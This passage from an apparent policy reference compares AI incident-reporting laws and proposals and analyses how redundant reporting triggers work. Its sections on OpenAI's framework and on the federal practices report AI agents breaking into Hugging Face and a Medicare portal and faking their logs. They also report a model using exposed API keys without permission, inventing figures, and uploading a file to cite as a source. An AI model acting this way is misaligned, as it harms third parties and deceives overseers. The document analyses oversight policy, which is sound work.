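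A mandate would also limit the developer's control over the inquiry. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the problem. They produced valuable evidence about the agents, but a reviewer of OpenAI's reportability decisions would need to find out what its staff knew and when.

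The public will see very little of what developers report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted to protect trade secrets. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined, and the Attorney General must produce a similar summary of employees' reports.

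Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of an intrusion could help the next attacker. But if the first summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether no serious incident happened, developers missed one, or one fell below the threshold. Cal OES could make the summary more useful by also stating how many reports it rejected and why, if it can do so without revealing secrets. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise concludes that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

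Another clause could mean that fewer authorities hear about an incident. Cal OES may decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least as strict as SB 53, and let developers comply with that instead. The federal document does not have to require reports to California. If it doesn't, developers would have less paperwork, but officials could no longer compare two accounts of the same event, as they did with Cruise's accounts.

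### From the user to the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats finished AI systems separately from the general-purpose models behind many of them. For a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, incident reporting can start with the user, whom the Act calls the deployer. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, the company that developed the system or had it developed. The deployer must then tell the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority.

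The provider must in turn report the incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

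These limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose an employer learns on 1 May that its software has been rejecting disabled applicants, and tells the provider on 12 May. If the limit runs from when the employer became aware, the provider has only four days left to report. That may be hard on the provider, but it gives providers a reason to make sure their customers can reach them quickly. If a deployer can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself. The authority should hear from at least one of them, and often both. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so nobody yet knows how well this works.

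The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (broadly, one of the most capable models) must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. A company that uses such a model has no matching duty unless it has also put the model into a high-risk system. Otherwise, the law requires no second party to report, although the provider's agents may cause harm in places where its own staff are unlikely to see it.

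The Commission's code of practice, which developers may choose to sign, partly makes up for this. It asks signatories to consider checking police and media reports for incidents, and to help users and other outsiders report them. It also sets fixed limits for "undue delay". A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, starting when it becomes aware that its model was involved.

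The five-day category does not depend on injury, so the code comes much closer than SB 53 to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If the five-day period had started on 20 July, a report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI might still have argued that the attack was not a "serious incident" as the Act defines it, or that the rules did not apply to the unreleased model involved.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. KQED names none of these authorities, so its account is not evidence that the AI Office received a notice or that any notice met the code's deadline.

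The Commission can demand documents from providers and evaluate their models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that break the rules. It could use these powers to check for missing reports, but the AI Office would first need a reason to use them.

### Enforcement so far

Accusations that OpenAI broke SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect, but they concerned its safety plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026). In September the group also complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety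 law with latest model releases*. Outsiders could make both complaints because the safety plans are public, but they have no comparable way to notice a missing incident report.

Penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation. O'Melveny explains that they apply to large frontier developers and that only the state's Attorney General can enforce them. A smaller frontier developer therefore has the same duty to report an incident but does not face this penalty for failing to do so.

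California's main legal action over AI incidents relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and others. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These laws let the state challenge OpenAI's testing and its public statements about safety without showing that anyone died or that an incident crossed a reporting threshold.

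The investigation also obtained information that the notification duty had not. NPR reports that the figure of more than 80 losses of control is higher than both the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers had found. But the state says OpenAI has not given it the details. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as warning that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

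California wants a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from that conduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. In that case, the court order may matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties, though a court could count violations very differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.

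## Proposals for second triggers and outside checks on AI developers

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Less than two weeks earlier, outside researchers had exposed an episode that the company had not made public. The procedure lets OpenAI's employees start a report. Other proposals, most of them draft bills or voluntary guidance, would give outside evaluators, auditors and government departments a role.

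### Any employee can flag a case

Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its agents had written to outside websites. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. This is a fair objection to the general claim that no standard existed, but the code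 does not obviously cover agents that fill a disused wiki with messages.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is the company's attempt at a standard for reporting behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment staff work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within 6 business days if it needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a short technical review. Complex cases follow a slower track with no fixed timetable.

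The framework makes every employee a redundant trigger, so an engineer who notices strange traffic does not have to convince a manager first. But every flag goes to the same reviewers. Employees can ask OpenAI to publish a case, but technical staff decide whether it does, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* points out. The reviewers are not an independent check because they work for the company that a disclosure would embarrass. If they have a mistaken idea of what counts as misalignment, they will make the same error however many employees flag a case.

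The slow track is a bigger weakness. It is meant for complex cases, especially those involving third parties, and OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack would have been handled on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases that people outside the company most need to hear about therefore have no deadline. Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because details of a weakness can help attackers until the victim has fixed it. This doesn't justify delaying a private notice to the victim, and OpenAI could have set a much shorter limit for that notice.

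OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures found exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use), used them without permission, and invented the figures when it could not find them. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. OpenAI said it had observed all six cases in the previous six months, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the upload to October 2025. If both are right, nobody noticed the upload for at least four months. OpenAI also warned that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave. To measure that, somebody would have to review a random sample of logs, as investigators did with hospital records.

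Employees also have to feel safe enough to flag a case. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, a separate OpenAI policy on raising concerns promises an acknowledgement within two business days, an update within 30 days, and a check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the case closes. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the risks of self-policing. Employees who agree with him will probably hesitate to flag anything. The retaliation check also comes too late for anyone the company dismisses while the case is open.

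### Reports to the Commerce Department

Two federal bills would send incident reports to the US Department of Commerce. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to forward the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs.

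A duty to report dangerous capabilities could apply before anybody is hurt, unlike three of the four categories in California's law. Much would depend on the thresholds, which the department would write in consultation with developers and other experts. Developers know best what they can detect from their logs, and a department that ignored them might demand thousands of useless reports. But developers also have an interest in a high threshold. As PYMNTS describes it, the bill relies on the developer to discover the event and decide to report it, so it adds a recipient and a deadline but not a second trigger.

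A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would add a second trigger for reporting safety problems. Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review each large developer and its models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an evaluator would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours. Developers would also have to report major safety incidents themselves, so the department could learn of the same problem from two sources. The draft is early and private, and Congress is considering several competing proposals.

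One objection is that evaluators may depend on the companies they check. If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, an evaluator that reports too readily risks losing the contract. The quality assurance manager at Dallas–Fort Worth was in a similar position, because the managers whose decisions he reviewed also rated his performance. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. Registration would help if the department could remove evaluators from the register for missing or ignoring serious problems. The department could reduce this dependence further by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

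The word "imminent" also limits what evaluators would have to report. Under the draft, the department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that would exceed the limits in California's definition of catastrophic risk (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed did harm on that scale. If the evaluators' duty has a similar threshold, they might not have to tell anyone about an agent they found inside a government portal.

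The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies that operate in many states, including Anthropic, would save money by following one rule. But if only the Commerce Department receives reports, officials won't have a second account to compare them with, which they did have in the Cruise case.

### Signatures, audits and daily fines

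New York legislators have proposed strengthening the RAISE Act before it takes effect. Their bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings and an outside auditor to examine its safety every year. PYMNTS reports that the bill would also extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, and require quarterly reports on research done by AI.

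An officer who has to sign a filing has a personal reason to ask staff whether it is complete. A required signature might have made one of the reviewers of Cruise's first crash report more careful about leaving out the dragging. Certification is much less useful when the company files nothing and there is nothing to sign. New York could fix this by requiring the officer to certify at regular intervals, even when there were no incidents, that the company has reported every incident it knows of. An executive who signed a false certification would find it hard to claim later that someone else was responsible for reporting.

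An annual audit can catch incidents the officer missed, but slowly. If incidents are spread evenly over the year and the auditor reviews them all at the end, they will be six months old on average. That is soon enough to measure how many reports are missing, but too late to warn a victim.

The bill would raise the maximum fine for a first violation from $1 million to $1 million a day, and set a maximum of $3 million a day for later violations. Under a single fixed fine, a company that is already a day late loses nothing more by waiting another month. Daily fines would remove that incentive to wait, but they could create a worse incentive to hide old violations. Suppose a company finds in July that it should have reported an incident in January. If the missing report counts as a continuing violation, admitting it could cost the company about $180 million, so it might prefer to say nothing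 and hope the auditor doesn't notice. The bill would work better if a company that found and reported its own mistake paid much less.

### What the federal practices cover

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The main category in the document is an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A control near miss is an event that falls short of this but presents a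 reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

These definitions are much broader than California's because they don't require a death or any loss to an outsider. The agencies can define incidents broadly because nobody faces a fine for failing to report one. If a legislature copied the wording into a mandatory reporting law, developers would want to know what makes an action "significant", and they would probably disagree about the answer.

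Several of the practices address weaknesses that the 2026 incidents exposed:

- Operators should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, and agents should not be able to reach them. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs.
- Staff should verify key facts themselves and cross-check them with models from a different family from the one that caused the incident. This makes a common-cause failure less likely than if a model reviews the work of its close relatives.
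- Operators should have channels through which outsiders can report problems to them.
- They should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target.

The practices also recommend independent external auditors and, where appropriate, public disclosure of details by developers "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is weaker than a deadline of a fixed number of days, because a company that waited to disclose until it had finished investigating could easily argue that it had complied.

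The definition leaves out some intrusions that victims would want to know about. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them into a hospital's network, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. This is partly reasonable, because researchers need to distinguish tricked models from those that misbehave unprompted. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga complains that the document is written only for the laboratories. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases from four developers between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His company may gain if potential victims spend more on security, but he makes a good practical point that the system an agent enters keeps its own log, which the agent doesn't write. Victims who keep those logs long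 enough can check a developer's account against them.

A candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which Hoefer notes is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings out of court. This is sensible advice for a company, but if many companies follow it, agencies may receive reports that list events and explain few of the reasons for them.

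### From a demand to a duty

The White House task force on AI has gone further than the three agencies, at least in its statements. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force called reporting and remedying such incidents a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the Axios report of this demand did not say how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that ignored it. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

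Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations to the president, which gives it until 1 February 2027. Clayton wants the public to see the government as the "cop on the beat" and also wants companies to talk to it candidly. These aims may conflict, because a company will probably be less candid with an official who might punish it.

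NIST has slower plans. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned update to the agency's main guidance on computer incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also intends to examine what AI developers should log and how they should share evidence. This work could provide better definitions for a later law, but it will not require anyone to report incidents.

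### What researchers would change

The research group GovAI published a policy brief on 18 September that covers much of the same ground. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
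4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third recommendation is partly a response to gaps in EU rules. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but the rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn. The fourth recommendation would help victims trigger notifications. Hugging Face detected the attack days before anyone could identify the attacker, and a reliable way to identify an agent's owner would have let it contact OpenAI directly.

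The safe harbour is the most open to dispute of the seven proposals. Air traffic controllers filed tens of thousands of reports under a similar promise, but the promise also made it harder for managers to act on some of them. A safe harbour for AI developers would need a limit. For example, it could protect a company that reports an incident within a few days of discovering it, but not one that waits until a journalist asks about it.

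Wei and Heim offer seven features for comparing such schemes: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. Since one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, they suggest that governments may need several systems with one goal each. For Washington, this would mean that the agency collecting candid accounts of near misses should not also impose penalties.

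They also argue that more kinds of people and organisations should report incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In one emergency department study they cite, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. Information about AI incidents is probably at least as scattered, because the developer, the company that deploys the model and the victim each see only part of what happened. None of the American proposals gives deploying companies a duty to report like the one the EU plans for users of high-risk systems.

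### Testing triggers on past incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to find where regulators' definitions miss events they were meant to catch, before a law depends on them. They combined rules from other fields and existing AI laws into eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI caused the event, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether it was a near miss. Three types of event lead to immediate escalation, whatever the harm so far: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control.

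The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, when, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the details to see what would change the answer. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert, and three to no action.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak of one episode, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, so a system that rates each one separately would never escalate. Gomez and colleagues caught this case by grouping incidents with the same root cause, as EU rules already require banks to do with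 related computer failures.

They also found that laws tend to require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer cannot see the harm. If a model helps somebody with a weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what the user did next. International health rules deal with a similar problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. California's technology department could propose a trigger that does not depend on confirmed harm in its annual review of the state's definitions.

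Some harm has no clear start. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that figure counted as a reportable incident, the company would have to report it every week and the reports would soon become meaningless, but if it didn't count, the authority would never hear of it. The researchers propose setting a tolerance for the rate and requiring a report when the rate goes outside it. With a hypothetical tolerance of 0.09%, for example, OpenAI would report a rise to 0.10% but not the usual 0.07%. Everyone would first have to agree on what to count, because a company could hide a rise by changing its definition.

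The same people designed the test's criteria and judged its results, and ten chosen incidents can't show what proportion of all incidents the criteria would miss. The two cases of accumulated harm, the images and the psychological harm, did not reach the required level 4 in any single category on the quantified scale. They escalated only when the researchers assessed the harm in aggregate, and another assessor might have decided differently. Still, a legislature could run the same exercise on a draft law in a few weeks. If someone had done this in 2025, California might have noticed how little its definitions cover.

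### The Medicare intrusion under each proposal

The table applies each proposal to the Medicare case. An OpenAI agent entered the portal on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The table assumes that each proposal was in force at the time, that OpenAI followed it, and that the reporting period started on 12 August.

| Proposal | Would it have covered the intrusion? | Step most likely to change | Latest date for a notice |
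|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Yes, probably on the slow track | Recognition, if an employee flagged it | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Only if the Commerce Department's thresholds did | Sending, but to the department | 19 August |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably not, as no catastrophe was imminent | Detection, if evaluators read the test logs | None for this event |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Probably not, if it keeps the present definition of an incident | Detection, at the annual audit | None for this event |
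| Federal practices | Yes, as a control incident | Detection, and sending to the victim | None |
| White House demand | Yes | Sending, to federal officials | 12 August, if "immediately" means the same day |

If OpenAI had put the case on one of its faster tracks, it would have aimed to publish by 20 or 28 August. But a public report is a poor way to notify a victim, especially if it does not name the portal. Under the House bill, the Commerce Department would have known 22 days before Services Australia did. The earlier notice would have helped Australia only if an American official had passed it on, and the bill's summary mentions only Congress as a further recipient. The White House demand has the same gap, although Clayton says his task force told Anthropic to assist the organisations affected by its agents.

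The federal practices come closest to what was needed in this case, because they recommend telling the victim directly. An immediate notice on 12 August would have saved 29 days, but no deadline for sending a notice could have shortened the 54 days before that. The practices also recommend a strict list of permitted websites and a monitor on the test's network traffic, either of which might have stopped the agent or revealed it on 19 June. The practices are voluntary, so the result depends on how carefully each developer follows them.

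None of the six proposals would have changed what happened after the email reached Services Australia, but an Australian law could have. The Australian government has been considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and it could require reports to go to an agency that works around the clock, such as the Australian Signals Directorate. With a 72-hour limit, chosen here only for illustration, the directorate would have heard by 15 August, a month before it actually did. The law would have to apply to foreign developers and count the time from discovery. Otherwise, OpenAI could have spent the same weeks confirming the facts before reporting.

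The criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested also suggest sending every notice to one authority. Grouping the Medicare intrusion with those at other Australian government websites would have revealed a pattern that a "low" rating for one portal could not show. In August only OpenAI could do this, because each victim could see only its own logs. An authority that received every notice could have made the same connection without relying on the developer to point it out.

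## What the cases share, and how much a second trigger adds

In seven of the ten cases below, someone outside the organisation supplied the trigger that worked. At Dallas–Fort Worth, it came from employees who bypassed their managers. The responsible organisation found the event on its own only in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, and it took more than a month both times.

| Case | Step that failed | Likely cause | Trigger that worked | What changed |
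|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M, *Brucella* infection | Sending | Some ignorance, and probably a motive to keep quiet | A watchdog group's request for records | Yearly training and drills, and a hotline that bypasses the responsible officer |
| Texas A&M, Q fever blood tests | Recognition | Unclear rule | Inspectors who read clinical records | The CDC began drafting guidance |
| CDC, contaminated flu sample | Passing the warning on to the agency's leaders | Unknown, though the rule was unclear | The laboratory that received the sample, though its warning then stalled | A later rule on a similar failure, which would not have covered this one |
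| Dallas–Fort Worth | Recognition | Motive | Whistleblowers, twice | Compulsory replays, then regional offices and detection software |
| Hospitals, 2008 patients | Mostly recognition | Ignorance and unclear rules | Federal reviewers who read medical records | Hospitals probably captured more harm by 2018, mostly through record review and monitoring |
| Nuclear plants, defective parts | Recognition | Unclear rule | Auditors | New guidance, though the 1991 clause remains |
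| Cruise | Sending a complete account | Motive, and a misunderstanding | Another agency that knew more | A reporting plan and quarterly meetings with the regulator |
| Hugging Face | Detection | None of the four | The victim | OpenAI searched its old logs and published a disclosure procedure |
| Medicare portal | Detection, then sending | Waiting for certainty, once OpenAI knew | OpenAI's log search | OpenAI says it has learned to tell several parts of government |
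| Philadelphia tip | Detection | None of the four | Anthropic's log search | Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal tests |

This tally probably exaggerates how well outsiders do. When an organisation catches its own missed report within a week, no hearing follows, so such cases rarely become public. The table also omits events that nobody noticed. It is therefore better evidence of how notifications fail than of how often each kind of trigger succeeds.

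In most of the older cases, people inside the organisation had the important facts early on and didn't pass them to the authority, whereas in the AI cases the developer didn't have the facts. A second person with the power to notify would not have helped OpenAI in the days after the Hugging Face attack, because the first person had nothing to report.

### Ignorance and motive

The cases differ most in whether the people involved would have reported the event if someone had explained the rule to them. Many of the hospital staff probably would have, but an explanation would have changed very little at Dallas–Fort Worth, because the managers there already knew the rule.

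The choice of a second trigger depends on whether the problem is ignorance or motive. If it is ignorance, a colleague in the same office can help, as long as she learned the rule from somebody else. If it is motive, even a colleague who knows the rule well will hardly help unless she has nothing to lose from the report, which usually means she has a different employer or at least a different boss. A shared motive can also be a common cause of failure. The seven managers at Dallas–Fort Worth had the same reasons to want a low count, so they gave no more protection than one manager would have.

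Unclear rules can hide a motive, as they may have done at the nuclear plants. An auditor who wants to separate honest confusion from self-interest should count unnecessary reports as well as missed ones. People who are merely confused should make some mistakes of each kind. If nearly all the mistakes favour the person who made the decision, more training is unlikely to fix the problem.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

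The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that one trigger, such as a responsible officer, misses 40% of reportable events. The organisation adds another that also misses 40%, for completely unrelated reasons. An event now goes unreported only if both miss it:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

A third such trigger reduces the share of events missed to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Three mediocre triggers together miss fewer than one event in fifteen, much better than most organisations could achieve by trying to perfect a single officer.

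But suppose that half of each trigger's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps everyone learned from a manual that wrongly describes 20% of reportable events as exempt. Each trigger still misses 40% of all events. It misses the whole exempt group, plus another 20% of the total, which is a quarter of the remaining 80%. With two triggers, the share missed is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25² = 0.25

and with three it is

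0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.21

Further triggers keep shrinking the second term but never touch the first, so no number of them can bring the total below 20%.

| Number of triggers | Missed, if the causes are unrelated | Missed, if 20% of events are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 20% |

Engineers know this limit well. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones (2025) states that adding identical units beyond two or three usually improves reliability little when common causes are significant. He attributes about a tenth of all failures to common causes. If the same share applied to the triggers in this example, the floor would be 4%, and two triggers would miss about 17.5%.

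Reporting systems are probably much worse than machinery in this respect. If everybody on a hospital ward had agreed that 62% of the harm in 2008 was not reportable, at least that share would have gone unreported, however many nurses could file a report. The federal reviewers could find these events because they used a different definition of harm.

A poor trigger that differs from the existing ones can therefore add more than a good one that resembles them. Suppose the second trigger misses 60% of events, but for reasons unrelated to the manual. The two together miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, slightly fewer than the 25% that two similar triggers miss, even though each similar trigger is much better on its own. Adding the poor but different trigger to two similar ones would reduce the share missed to 15%, while adding a third similar one would reduce it only to 21%.

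### Where the second trigger joins the chain

How much a second trigger adds also depends on how many steps it bypasses. In the illustrative chain at the start of this reference, 39% of events produced a notice that reached the right recipient.

If the organisation adds a second detector as good as the first, and the two make unrelated mistakes, detection rises from 80% to 96%. But every event still has to go through the same officer, so the share that reaches the authority rises only from 39% to 47%. Suppose instead that the organisation keeps its original detector and an outsider, such as a victim, can notify the authority directly. Even if the outsider succeeds with only one event in five, independently of the organisation, the authority learns of 1 − 0.61 × 0.80, or about 51%, of events.

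Employees who flag cases under OpenAI's framework are like the second detector, because the same reviewers still decide what happens to every flag.

### What counts as different

It is harder than it sounds to judge whether two triggers are really different. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, describes the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too big for the system to handle and shut down. An identical backup had taken the same data, reached the same result and shut down too. In another case, all three engines of a Lockheed airliner failed, although their machinery was separate, because the same maintenance staff had left the same seals out of each one.

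Engineers respond to this partly by building the backup to a different design. This helps, but Downer reports that in experiments such backups improved safety less than fully independent ones would have. Designers with a similar education who receive the same specification tend to make similar choices. Two compliance officers who attended the same course are likely to do so too, even if they work for different companies.

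Engineers can also give the backup different inputs. An aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the others. A victim's own logs have the same advantage over a second reading of the developer's logs, because an agent that has faked the developer's logs may mislead both reviewers.

Even then, the triggers are never fully independent. A developer and a victim might both buy monitoring software from the same company, or use the same AI model to sort their alerts. The figures for unrelated causes in the table above are best treated as a limit that real triggers approach but seldom reach.

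### Landau's case for overlap

Governments and scholars have often treated overlap as waste. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, calls this the dominant academic position and cites a government count of 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality. The political scientist Martin Landau had defended overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He recalled a flight on which the airliner had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and told Landau that planes had safety factors built into them. The example fits the arithmetic because the pilot relied on different equipment that could do part of the rudder's job.

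In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argued that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect its errors. A regulator that hears from only one officer at each company is in this position. It can check whether a report is internally consistent, but it can't compare the report with another account or tell when a report is missing. A second, overlapping source gives it another account to compare, as in the Cruise case, and a way to estimate how many events both sources missed.

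Landau also wanted governments to try several competing policies separately and at the same time, because any plan is an experiment and needs something to compare it with. AI incident laws are a good candidate for this because California, New York and the EU use different definitions and reporting deadlines. Legislators could eventually compare which incidents are reported under each law. A single federal law that overrode the states would remove part of that comparison.

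Still, overlap is not always useful. Doran argues that Congress seldom chooses redundancy on its merits, and that duplicate programmes arise because committees with overlapping responsibilities compete for territory. Nobody designed those programmes to fail for different reasons, so there is little cause to expect that they will. Several AI reporting duties would have the same defect if they all depended on one company's decision about what happened.

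### Sagan's warning

Unlike the people in an office, the parts of Landau's airliner are also unaware of each other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work on overlapping agencies for treating their behaviour as fixed, when each can choose how hard to work. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure.

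According to extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he gave three reasons. An added part can cause a failure that disables all the others. People may put in less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. And people who feel protected by a backup may take more risks.

Adding a part can do harm. In an example from Downer, each aircraft engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. If none explodes, the plane can fly on any one engine. On those figures, about 2.8% of flights end in disaster with two engines and 3.9% with four. The extra engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one explodes.

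The equivalent at a nuclear site is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. In notification, it might be an extra recipient who leaks confidential reports. If a leak revealed the names of air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, controllers might stop reporting to anyone, and the authority would then lose its best source of information.

### When each person relies on the other

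Shirking is the most obvious danger for notification duties. Suppose that one officer reports 60% of events. The organisation gives a colleague the same duty, and each of them now reports only 35%, because each assumes that the other will take care of it. The chance that at least one of them reports an event is

1 − 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.58

The organisation now has two officers and slightly fewer reports than before. The break-even rate is about 37% each, so each officer's rate has to fall by more than a third before adding the second officer reduces the number of reports.

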